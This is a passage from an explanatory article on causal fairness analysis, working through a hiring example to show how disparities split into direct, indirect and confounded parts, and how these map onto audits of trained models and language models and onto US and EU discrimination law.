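The last model has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to reduce the same bounds that the test uses. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-White offenders, while the model trained on the bounds predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so we can see what the method does but can't tell whether the chosen Γ was large enough. The 2025 paper on partial identification mentioned earlier also seeks bounds for counterfactual fairness.

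### How fragile are fairness audits?

Fawkes and colleagues used similar methods to check how much common fairness measures can be trusted. They assumed an auditor who sees the attribute, the real-world outcome and the model's prediction, but none of the model's other inputs. They considered three problems:

- the recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the real one, as when performance reviews stand in for the quality of an employee
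- part of the population may be missing
- the organisation's other policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default.

These problems are common in the datasets that fairness researchers use. The paper's detailed list covers 12 datasets tied to a real decision. All 12 have at least one of the problems, and eight have all three. (The main text refers to 14 datasets and reports that about 60% have all three.)

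In the main experiment, the researchers trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets, combining three types of model with six fairness constraints. They then computed how unfair each classifier could really be for a given amount of error in the data, and found that even small amounts could make a fairness result nearly meaningless.

Demographic parity, which compares the rates of positive predictions between groups, was the most robust measure. It is the measured disparity without controls, and it does not use the outcome, so errors in the outcome cannot affect it. Measures that compare error rates were less robust, and measures that compare how often a given prediction is correct were the least robust.

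Combining problems made the worst case worse. On the Adult dataset, the researchers trained a classifier to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. When they allowed for up to 5% of outcomes being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing, the upper bound on the difference in error rates reached its maximum possible value. Real errors may have a much smaller effect, but the data alone could not rule out this worst case.

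### When people disagree about the graph

Sensitivity analysis usually starts from a graph and varies the strength of what is missing. The arrows themselves may also be in dispute. In the running example, suppose one auditor thinks that status shapes belief, while another thinks that belief shapes status, perhaps because conservatives choose better-paid careers. The second auditor replaces the first two equations with

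- A = U_A, with variance 2
- Z = 0.5A + U_Z, where U_Z has variance 0.5.

The equations for the employer and the score stay the same, and both models produce the same distribution of all four variables. But status is a mediator in the second model, so the +0.3 that the first auditor calls confounding bias is part of the effect. The first auditor reports a total effect of −0.7, and the second reports −0.4.

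Data can refute some graphs. Both auditors assume that status and employer are unrelated among candidates with the same belief, so if the records showed otherwise, both graphs would be wrong. But no test on these four variables can favour one auditor over the other. Information about timing might help to decide between them. If the records measure the parents' wealth during a candidate's childhood, the candidate's adult beliefs cannot have caused it.

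Kilbertus and colleagues accept that experts can often draw an approximately correct graph of a few variables, but say that completing it often requires untestable assumptions. They cite earlier work that makes a predictor fair under several rival graphs at once. An auditor can similarly report the effect under each plausible graph, which here means reporting both −0.7 and −0.4.

A single arrow in the causal graph can also determine whether a quantity is identified. Fawkes and colleagues examined the false negative rate of a predictor trained on the COMPAS data, meaning the share of reoffenders it had rated low-risk. Some reoffending is never recorded. If, among people who reoffend, the chance of detection depends only on race, the recorded reoffenders of each race are representative of all reoffenders of that race. The records then give the correct false negative rate for each race, however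 much reoffending goes undetected.

If the graph also has an arrow from a person's other characteristics to detection, for example because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the data give only a range for the rate. The range widens as more reoffending goes undetected. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time, so that an auditor can see which assumption produces a precise answer and judge whether that assumption is realistic.

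## What changes when the output comes from a trained model

Suppose the company trains a model on past scores and uses it to score new candidates. Y is now the score in the training data, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of it. Given enough data, a linear model with belief, status and employer as inputs learns the equation for Y without the noise:

Ŷ = −0.5A + 0.6Z − 0.4M.

This helps the auditor in one respect, because nothing can affect Ŷ except through the inputs, and the auditor can run the model on any candidate, real or invented. But "changing the attribute" can now mean two different things.

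### Editing an input or changing the person

An auditor can raise the belief field in a candidate's record by one unit and run the model again. The prediction falls by 0.5, which is the direct effect. If the candidate had actually been one unit more conservative, the employer variable would also have been 0.5 higher, and the prediction would have fallen by 0.7, which is the total effect.

A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a causal analysis must specify when and how the sensitive attribute changes. Editing the belief field in a candidate's record changes belief only when the model scores the candidate, after their career is already fixed. A real difference in belief would have come years earlier and could have affected their choice of employer.

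Relative to the total effect, the whole gap between the two answers is overcontrol bias. Editing one field holds all the other inputs fixed, as does a regression that controls for all of them. In Detommaso and colleagues' formula, confounding and selection enter as covariances with the output. A deterministic model's output cannot vary once all its inputs are fixed, so these covariances are zero and only the overcontrol bias remains, which is +0.2 as before.

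The direct effect of belief on the model is therefore easy to measure, but it may differ from the direct effect in the process that produced the training data. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, point out that a model is causal with respect to its own predictions, even if it misrepresents the causes of real decisions. Take the earlier version of the example in which unrecorded commercial skill affects both the employer and the score. A model trained on the recorded variables learns

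Ŷ = −0.6A + 0.6Z − 0.2M.

Editing the belief field now gives −0.6, which is the correct direct effect for the model, although the direct effect on the original scores was −0.5. The indirect effect is −0.1 instead of −0.2, so the total effect is still −0.7. The extra −0.1 in the direct effect would have been collider bias in a study of the original scores, but it is now part of how the model treats candidates.

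### Dropping the attribute from the inputs

A company might respond by removing belief from the inputs and retraining. In the original example, status and employer both carry information about belief, and the best linear estimate of A from them is 0.8Z + 0.4M. The retrained model in effect substitutes this estimate for A:

Ŷ = −0.5(0.8Z + 0.4M) + 0.6Z − 0.4M = 0.2Z − 0.6M.

The model no longer has a belief field to edit, so the input-edit slope is zero. But the weight on the employer has grown from −0.4 to −0.6. One more unit of conservatism raises M by 0.5 and so lowers the prediction by 0.3. This indirect effect is 50% larger than it was when the model used belief as an input. An auditor who controlled for all the inputs would find no disparity and pass the model, missing the entire total effect of −0.3.

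In an example from Grabowicz and colleagues, loan officers charge interest based on salary and race, and race has a correlation of r with a measure of the applicant's zip code. A model trained without race gives the zip code measure a weight proportional to r, although the officers never used it. The researchers call this induced discrimination.

Their remedy is to train the model with the attribute and then average its predictions over the attribute's distribution in the population. The other inputs keep their original weights. If the attribute's influence on an input is also unacceptable, they correct that input first. In the running example, this means replacing M with M − 0.5A, the part of the employer variable that belief did not cause.

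| Model | Prediction | Input-edit slope | Total effect | Raw slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with belief | −0.5A + 0.6Z − 0.4M | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Retrained without belief | 0.2Z − 0.6M | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Averaged over belief | 0.6Z − 0.4M | 0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Averaged, with corrected employer | 0.2A + 0.6Z − 0.4M | +0.2 | 0 | +0.3 |

In the last row, belief has no total effect on the prediction, but editing the belief field shows that the model adds 0.2 points per unit of conservatism. This offsets what conservatives lose through their employers. An auditor who relied on input edits would object to this model and approve the retrained one.

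Grabowicz and colleagues tested the averaging method on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. Most competing methods produced smaller differences between groups, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of the inputs most closely correlated with it. (The COMPAS results do not describe the original data, because the researchers removed 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended in order to exaggerate the racial bias.)

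### Inherited and added disparities

A disparity in a model's decisions may already exist in the training data, or it may arise when a company turns predictions into decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an extreme example. A company used to hire 49% of female and 51% of male applicants. It trains a model whose only input is gender, and the model correctly predicts these probabilities. The company then hires everyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%, which means every man and no women. Of the 100 percentage point gap, 2 points come from the company's past decisions and 98 from the cutoff.

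To separate the two sources in general, they define the margin complement as the yes-or-no decision minus the predicted probability. The disparity in decisions is then the disparity in probabilities plus the disparity in margin complements, and the same is true of its direct, indirect and spurious parts. They also prove that, if the predicted probabilities are accurate and there is no hidden confounding, each part of the disparity in probabilities equals the corresponding part in the training outcome. The disparity in probabilities is therefore the inherited share, and the disparity in margin complements is the share added by turning probabilities into decisions.

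The coin example shows that a cutoff can change the causal make-up of a disparity as well as its size. A model trained on the earlier selection decisions predicts probabilities of 60% for rich conservatives, 70% for rich liberals, 20% for poor conservatives and 30% for poor liberals. With a cutoff of 50%, the company selects everyone who is rich and nobody who is poor.

| | In the predicted probabilities | Added by the cutoff | In the decisions |
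|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of being conservative | −10 points | +10 | 0 |
| Confounding bias | +24 points | +36 | +60 points |
| Measured disparity | +14 points | +46 | +60 points |

The cutoff removes the penalty for conservatism, but the measured disparity more than quadruples because 80% of conservatives are rich, compared with only 20% of liberals.

A cutoff can also move a disparity from one causal path to another without changing its size. Suppose 70% of male and 50% of female applicants have a PhD. The past hiring rate was 10% for women without a PhD. Being male added 10 points and a PhD added 50. Men's overall rate was 20 points higher, with 10 points direct and 10 through the PhD. With a cutoff of 50%, the company hires exactly the applicants with PhDs. The gap is still 20 points, but all of it is now indirect.

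(This adapts an example from *Mind the Gap*, where the formula for the gap after the cutoff would give 40 points with these numbers. That formula is right for a qualification measured on a continuous scale, but not for the yes-or-no PhD in the printed equations.)

Plecko and Bareinboim applied the method to three datasets. For patients in intensive care in Boston, they trained a model to predict death in hospital or a stay of more than ten days, and supposed that the half with the highest predicted risk would stay in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely to be chosen, and the cutoff increased this effect. The increase was large for only a small minority of patients. In US census data, they considered a bonus for employees whom a model predicts to earn more than the median. A direct effect of gender made men more likely to get the bonus, and part of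 that effect again came from the cutoff.

In the COMPAS data, race had no statistically significant direct effect on actual reoffending, but it did have one on the tool's predictions. The prediction itself seems to have added a disparity before any cutoff was applied. The COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, so an auditor could not have found this effect by editing a race field. A direct effect here is one that does not run through the recorded mediators, so it may still run through questionnaire answers that are missing from the public data.

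### Unequal predictions from equal outcomes

A model can add a disparity even without a cutoff. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) measure this as "introduced total variation", the size of the group difference in predictions minus the size of the group difference in the training outcomes.

In one example, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women have equal aptitude, and half of each group passes the final test. The model's input is an initial test that is biased against women. Among people with high aptitude, 90% of women and all men pass this initial test. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of each group pass it.

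| Predicted chance of passing the final test | Model without gender | Model with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Women who failed the initial test | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Men who failed the initial test | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Women who passed the initial test | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Men who passed the initial test | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| All women | 48% | 50% |
| All men | 52% | 50% |

(The paper prints 1% for men who failed the initial test, but its assumptions imply 5%.)

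Without gender as an input, the model cannot account for a failed initial test being weaker evidence about a woman's aptitude than about a man's. Its average prediction is 4 points lower for women than for men, although their outcomes are equal. Adding gender removes this gap. The direct effect of being a woman is then about +4.3 points, given women's initial test results, and the indirect effect through the initial test is −4.3 points. An auditor who changed only the gender field would again flag the model, even though gender has no total effect on its predictions.

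Ashurst and colleagues prove that this remedy works more generally. If a model takes the protected attribute as an input and is trained to predict the average outcome, the best possible model adds nothing to the overall group difference. The guarantee does not cover suboptimal models or decisions made with a cutoff. It also applies to groups, not individuals. For example, women who passed the initial test get slightly lower predictions when the model uses gender.

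Researchers tested how often predictors add disparity by generating random six-variable causal models whose graphs all allow an optimal predictor to add it. The added disparity exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the causal models when training rewarded correct yes-or-no predictions, and in 16% when it rewarded predicting the average outcome.

The overall difference can also shrink while the part that runs along one path grows. In another of their examples, reviewers give degrees in mathematics and statistics a score of 5 each, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of mathematicians and women 80% of statisticians. A model that uses only the degree predicts 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but all of it now runs through the degree, which contributed nothing to the gap in the reviewers' scores. An auditor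 who regarded the degree as a legitimate criterion might approve the model, although the two predictions differ only because the reviewers added a point for men and subtracted one for women.

### Results for three benchmark models

*CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) describes an open-source Python library that uses the causal explanation formula to split the disparity in a model's predictions into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Where the size of a part depends on the order of the changes, the library averages the results from the two orders. For the Berkeley admissions data, this would give a direct effect of −3.5 points and an indirect effect of +17.7 points.

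Mahajan trained logistic regressions on Adult and COMPAS and a random forest on law school data, where the outcome is a student's average grade.

| Comparison | Disparity | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men and women | 20.3 points | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Adult: White men and Black women | 22.1 points | 15.2 | 6.9 | 0 |
| COMPAS: Black and White defendants | 32.6 points | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
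| COMPAS: Black men and White women | 62.0 points | 51.3 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Law school: White and Black students | 0.98 grade points | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0 |

Most of the Adult model's disparity seems to come from the data. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* analysed the incomes in the dataset instead of a model's predictions and found a gap of about 19 points, about 16 of them direct. The two analyses may not use the same causal graph, so the match is only suggestive.

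For COMPAS, the large direct effect found when comparing Black men with White women is partly due to a change in which variables count as confounders. Mahajan treats age and gender as confounders when race alone is the protected attribute. When the attribute combines race and gender, only age remains a confounder, and any effect of gender counts towards the direct and indirect effects.

For the law school data, the library also estimates how much a person's prediction would change if their race, and everything it affects, were different. Mahajan reports a change of 0.001 grade points and concludes that the model is fair to individuals but not to groups. But the graph for these data has no confounders, so the individual changes can vary but should average about 0.98, the same as the group disparity. Either at least one of the two estimates is wrong, or they describe different quantities.

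Removing race from the law school model increased the individual measure from 0.001 to 0.50 in absolute terms. The retrained hiring model would lead us to expect an increase, since grades and test scores would take over some of the influence of race, but the size of the increase is as uncertain as the measure itself. The paper's individual results for COMPAS are also inconsistent, with a change of 0.055 in the table and 55% in the text.

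Mahajan reports no confidence intervals and acknowledges that the results depend on the causal graph and on the absence of hidden confounding. The method can split differences in error rates only if the model uses no mediators, so for COMPAS and Adult the library could analyse only a version without mediators, not the model under audit. Removing the mediators from the COMPAS model widened the racial gap in false positive rates from 25 to 41 points. The Adult model without mediators predicted a low income for everyone.

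### Direct and indirect parts in linear models

Another method, from *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025), splits the disparity without a causal graph. It starts from the strict form of demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, its measure of unfairness is the variance of the groups' average predictions plus the variance of the groups' standard deviations.

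Suppose there are equal numbers of liberals (A = 0) and conservatives (A = 1), and the model is Ŷ = −0.5A − 0.4M. The employer variable M has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among liberals, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2 among conservatives.

| Part | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the weight on A | 0.0625 |
| Indirect | different average employers | 0.01 |
| Interaction | both penalties fall on the same group | 0.05 |
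| Structural | a wider spread of employers among conservatives | 0.04 |

The interaction appears because the measure squares the difference between groups. The gap in averages is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 points, and 0.7² exceeds 0.5² + 0.2². The structural part would remain even if the two averages were equal, with conservatives overrepresented among both the highest and the lowest predictions.

"Indirect" here covers any association between the attribute and the other inputs, whatever its cause. In the running example, status adds +0.3 to the slope of the prediction on belief and the employer adds −0.2, so Tierny and colleagues would treat the net +0.1 as the indirect contribution to the difference in averages. A causal analysis would report the +0.3 as confounding bias and the −0.2 as an indirect effect. Their method can therefore show which weights produce a disparity, but not whether changing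 the attribute would change the other inputs.

### Constraining the slope along each path

For a continuous attribute such as age, a developer can control the effect along each causal path by constraining the model's derivatives during training. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) sorts the paths into allowed and not allowed. Its method requires the effect along every path that is not allowed, which is the product of the derivatives at each step, to be zero. Along allowed paths, each derivative of the model must match the corresponding derivative in the real process.

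If the direct path is the only one not allowed, the retrained model, 0.2Z − 0.6M, meets the first requirement but not the second, because the weight on the employer should be −0.4. The model that meets both is 0.6Z − 0.4M, which averaging over belief also produced.

Such a model does not always exist. Edström and colleagues prove that both requirements can hold only if the attribute does not change the influence of the allowed input (∂²E[Y]/∂A∂Z = 0). Adding the earlier term 0.2AZ to the score makes the system penalise conservatism less in richer candidates. Each unit of status then adds 0.6 + 0.2A points, so a model cannot reproduce the influence of status without using belief.

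Their training method starts with an unconstrained neural network and then adjusts it with two penalties, one for using paths that are not allowed and one for changing the influence of allowed inputs. The developer can vary the two weights when the requirements conflict. In a simulation where the attribute lowered the outcome and two correlated inputs raised it, penalising only the direct path cut the weights on those inputs from 1 to about 0.5 each. (A least-squares model without the attribute would have weights of 0.4 and 0.8, so the network may not have fully adjusted.)

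The researchers also trained networks on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with race, sex and age as protected attributes. They allowed effects through prior offences and the degree of the charge, but no direct effects.

| Model | Accuracy | Remaining direct influence | Change in allowed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalty on direct influence only | 64% | 0 | 0.38 |
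| Attributes replaced by typical values | 63% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Both penalties, ten times more weight on direct influence | 65% | 0 | 0.22 |
| Both penalties, equal weights | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Equal weights gave the best compromise, but the method is less reliable for yes-or-no attributes. A network's output can be nearly flat around 0 and around 1 but still differ between them. With equal weights, the remaining influence of sex was 0.01 when measured by the slope and 0.11 when measured by switching the value from 0 to 1. For such attributes, Edström and colleagues recommend penalising the difference between the outputs at 0 and 1.

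Both penalties leave the allowed indirect effects in place. To block a path through a mediator, a developer can replace the mediator with a prediction made without the attribute. This requires data on the mediator's other causes, and the running example has none for the employer, so the prediction would be the same for everyone and the model would lose all its information about employers.

### Swapping names in language models

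A language model that reads a résumé has no field for race or for a belief about race, so auditors edit a signal, such as the applicant's name, and leave the rest of the text alone. The correspondence audit of fourteen language models described in the opening section works this way, so it measures only the direct effect of the signal.

Even the direct effect may not carry over to résumés that don't state the candidate's belief. Suppose a language model has learned to predict scores from résumés in the running example, some of which mention the candidate's politics. When a résumé states the candidate's belief, the best prediction is −0.5A + 0.6Z − 0.4M. When it doesn't, the best prediction is 0.2Z − 0.6M, because the employer also serves as a clue to belief. One model could follow both rules, and an auditor who swapped statements of belief would find the direct penalty of −0.5 but miss that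 the model penalises certain employers more heavily when candidates leave their politics out.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits disparities into direct, indirect and spurious parts, both for language models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, and for three real-world datasets. In the real-world diabetes data, differences in education, income, body mass index and exercise add 2.7 percentage points to the disparity between two groups, while one group's younger age subtracts 5.2 points. A language model could match the overall disparity and still get both parts wrong if the errors cancelled out.

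## Which parts count as discrimination

The raw disparity of −0.4 in the running example consists of a direct effect of −0.5, an indirect effect of −0.2 and a confounding bias of +0.3. If the law protected political belief, most people would call the direct effect discrimination. (Neither Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, nor the EU's equality directives list political belief, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.) There is much less agreement about the indirect effect, and least about the confounding bias.

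### The dispute over confounding

Binkytė and colleagues say that a correlation produced by a common cause "should not count as discrimination", and they say the same of one produced by selection. On this view, if a system rewards wealth and conservatives tend to be rich, the system is responding to wealth, and the correlation between conservatism and reward is not evidence of how it treats conservatism.

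Zhang and Bareinboim count correlation due to common causes as a form of indirect discrimination. They call it "indirect spurious" discrimination, to distinguish it from "indirect causal" discrimination, which runs through mediators. They include it because fairness analysis, unlike most causal research, is meant to measure how outcomes vary with the attribute as people actually have it, and confounders contribute to that variation. Calling a disparity discrimination in this sense does not mean that anyone broke the law. In their example, a company that hires no religious believers defends itself by saying that it selects on education, which Zhang and Bareinboim treat as a legitimate criterion.

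In Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure, the analyst first lists the variables covered by business necessity, the defence that a practice serves a genuine need of the business. A direct effect that differs significantly from zero is evidence of disparate treatment. An indirect or spurious effect is evidence of disparate impact, unless the variables that produce it are on the list.

They apply the procedure to 2018 US census data in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The direct part was $9,980 and the indirect part, through family status, education and job, was $5,126. The spurious part, from age, race and nationality, was −$1,675. Their analyst decides that the spurious part is not discriminatory and tests only the other two. Had the analyst also accepted the mediators as necessary, only the $9,980 would have counted. The basic version of the procedure accepts or rejects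 all the mediators together, so accepting education would also mean accepting marital status. (A later part of the paper handles finer distinctions.)

The two camps use the same arithmetic to answer different questions. A confounded difference is a real difference in outcomes, whereas overcontrol and selection bias are usually products of the analysis. Overcontrol bias disappears when the auditor drops the control, and the selection bias in the union records disappears when the auditor finds the missing people. In the coin example, the system selects liberals 14 percentage points less often than conservatives, and a better analysis would not change how many are hired.

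### Redlining as a test case

Suppose a lender practises redlining, which means refusing people because of where they live. It receives applications from 500 Black and 500 White people. Without looking at race, it refuses half of the applicants from one district and a tenth of those from elsewhere.

| | Black applicants | Refused | White applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the district | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
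| Elsewhere | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The disparity is 24 points. In real cities, race and place are linked in two ways. If the only link is that landlords and estate agents steered Black families into the district, place is a mediator and all 24 points are an effect of race. If the only link is that people inherit both from their parents, the 24 points are confounding bias and the effect is zero.

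Under the rule of Binkytė and colleagues, discrimination is therefore either 24 points or zero, depending on the city's history, although the lender does the same thing in both cases. Their paper also suggests using a candidate's postal code as a stand-in for socio-economic status when adjusting for confounding. They warn that an imperfect stand-in leaves some bias behind, but the problem here is worse, because an auditor who compared applicants within each district would find no disparity.

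Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code among the confounders without saying whether place affects race or race affects place. Their procedure handles redlining better because it counts both indirect and spurious effects towards disparate impact, so the lender has to justify its use of location in either case.

A business justification may cover only part of the disparity. Suppose a rule based on income and debts would predict repayment just as well and refuse 20% of applicants inside the district and 10% elsewhere. Black applicants are 60 percentage points more likely to live in the district, so the disparity under this rule would be 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The other 18 points come from the lender's use of location and have no business justification.

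### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII forbids employers to treat people worse "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which is the basis for disparate treatment claims. Since 1991 the statute has also set out the test for disparate impact. Once a plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

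In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims. Xiang stresses in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that the Court required "robust causality" between the decision rule and the unequal outcomes. A total effect measures how race affects the individual, but the plaintiff has to show only how the rule affects the disparity. In the redlining example, replacing the lender's rule cuts the disparity from 24 points to 6, whether place is a mediator or a confounder. So excluding the confounded part makes sense when estimating the effect of race, but not when testing for disparate impact.

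Under Article 2 of the EU's Racial Equality Directive (2000/43/EC), direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Directive 2000/78/EC defines both terms similarly for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment.

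| Part of the disparity | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | evidence of disparate treatment | evidence of direct discrimination |
| Indirect effect | disparate impact, unless the practice is necessary | indirect discrimination, unless the practice is justified |
| Confounding bias | the same as for an indirect effect | the same as for an indirect effect |
| Overcontrol bias, or selection bias from the auditor's sample | an error in the evidence | an error in the evidence |

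The legal and causal categories match only approximately, because the legal ones depend partly on reasons and the causal ones on paths. A lender that chose its districts to avoid Black applicants would be engaging in disparate treatment, even though race affects its decisions only through place. In *CHEZ* (2015), a comparable case before the EU's Court of Justice, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. Ruling on a complaint by a woman who was not Roma herself, the Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination.

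In *Dekker* (1990), the same court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason. On a causal graph, pregnancy would be a mediator between sex and hiring, so the effect of sex would be indirect.

Courts may also refuse to let one part of a disparity offset another. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black and 80% of White candidates for promotion passed a written test. The employer then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that the employer could not defend the test by pointing to this final result. By the same reasoning, the +0.3 that conservatives gain from being richer would not excuse the −0.2 they lose through their previous employers.

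### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 told agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Several have since acted:

- **Lending:** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from July 21, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never before, in nearly 50 years, taken the position that the act does not authorise such claims.
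- **Housing:** The housing department proposed rescinding its regulation and leaving the doctrine to the courts, as described in Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework*.
- **Transport and education:** The transport department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The education department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
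- **Employment:** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 provision in Title VII or overturn the 2015 ruling on housing, so private plaintiffs can still sue under both. The law on lending is less settled. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had sued over the CFPB's rule on October 29.

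If regulators pursue only disparate treatment, in practice only the direct effect matters. The hiring model retrained without belief has no direct effect and would probably pass, although it still penalises conservatism by 0.3 points through the employer. Xiang describes a 2019 housing proposal that would have written this narrow standard into law by protecting algorithms that use neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. The final rule dropped that protection.

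The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases. One of its arguments, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, is that such liability effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race. In the hiring models, bringing the total effect of belief to zero did require decisions based on the attribute, because it meant adding 0.2 points per unit of conservatism. But averaging over belief cut the total effect from −0.3 to −0.2 without using anyone's belief to score them.

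### Requirements that carry earlier discrimination

An indirect effect has at least two steps, and different people may be responsible for each. In *Griggs*, the first step led from race to the diploma. In 1960, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court noted that Black people had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. Duke Power did not run those schools, but it was responsible for the second step, from the diploma to promotion.

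A requirement can be necessary for the job and still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that Berkeley's use of department choice might be acceptable, but in their toy model, social pressure makes women less likely to choose science.

Suppose that, in the running example, half of the link between belief and previous employer exists because some employers used to reject conservatives, and the other half because conservatives preferred to work elsewhere. The indirect effect of −0.2 then consists of −0.1 from past rejection and −0.1 from preference. If experience at certain employers is necessary for the job, a court might excuse both parts. Someone who thinks that companies should not pass on the results of past discrimination would still object to the part from past rejection.

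This disagreement reflects two principles that Xiang contrasts. Anti-classification forbids treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute, which covers the direct effect. Anti-subordination aims to dismantle hierarchies between groups, so it also gives weight to indirect effects and confounding, particularly when they harm an already disadvantaged group. The decomposition gives both sides the same numbers, but it doesn't determine which principle to adopt.

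### Can race or sex be a cause?

All of this assumes that the effect of a protected attribute is a meaningful quantity. The statistician Paul Holland doubted this in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), where he defended the maxim "no causation without manipulation", meaning that something can be a cause only if it could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He accepted that coaching could cause a student to do well in an exam, since her teacher could have withheld it, but not that being a woman could, since no experiment could give the same student a different sex.

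If Holland is right, the measured disparity still exists, but it can't be split into effect and bias. The split requires E[Y_0 | A=1], the average output that one group would get with the other group's attribute, and that number would not exist.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a different objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes out in New York disguised as a White man. She argues that counterfactual tests likewise treat race as something that can be switched while the person stays the same. In her view, race is a social category, and being Black in the United States partly means occupying a certain position in housing, schooling and policing.

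Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the point for causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A structural causal model assumes modularity, which means one equation can change while the others stay the same. For instance, the equation M = 0.5A + U_M implies that we could cut the link between attribute and employer without changing the attribute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are constitutive of it, meaning they are part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, having a spouse is part of being married rather than an effect of it, so nobody could remove the spouse and keep the marriage. If the fields that women are expected to study are part of the social meaning of sex, then an arrow from sex to department misdescribes the relationship as causal.

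### Three replies

Some researchers study perceptions of the attribute instead of the attribute itself. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this approach in 2011, and correspondence audits and the study of prosecutors described earlier both use it. It meets Holland's objection because an experimenter can change the name on a résumé. It also fits disparate treatment well, because an employer can discriminate only on what it perceives or infers. However, it leaves out earlier effects of race, as correspondence audits do. It also does not fully answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, since a name signals race only because of its social associations and may also signal class.

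*Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into components such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. Researchers can vary some of these in experiments, or compare people of the same race who differ in one of them. In the redlining example, moving an applicant into the district raises the chance of refusal by 40 percentage points, whatever the applicant's race. This reply accepts much of the constitutive view and still produces testable estimates. But it does not give a single total effect of race, and the effects of the components need not add up to such a total. It also requires a decision about which components count as part of race.

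The third reply, which Plečko and Bareinboim share with Pearl, is to define the effect by the equations, so that the attribute doesn't have to be changeable in reality. This keeps the whole decomposition, including the total effect and the confounding bias, but the result can't be checked by experiment. The reply answers Holland's objection but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's, because it assumes the modular equations that they reject.

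### What happens to overcontrol and confounding

The choice between these replies can change which estimate is biased. In the running example, after the auditor controls for status, the slope is −0.7 without a control for the employer and −0.5 with one.

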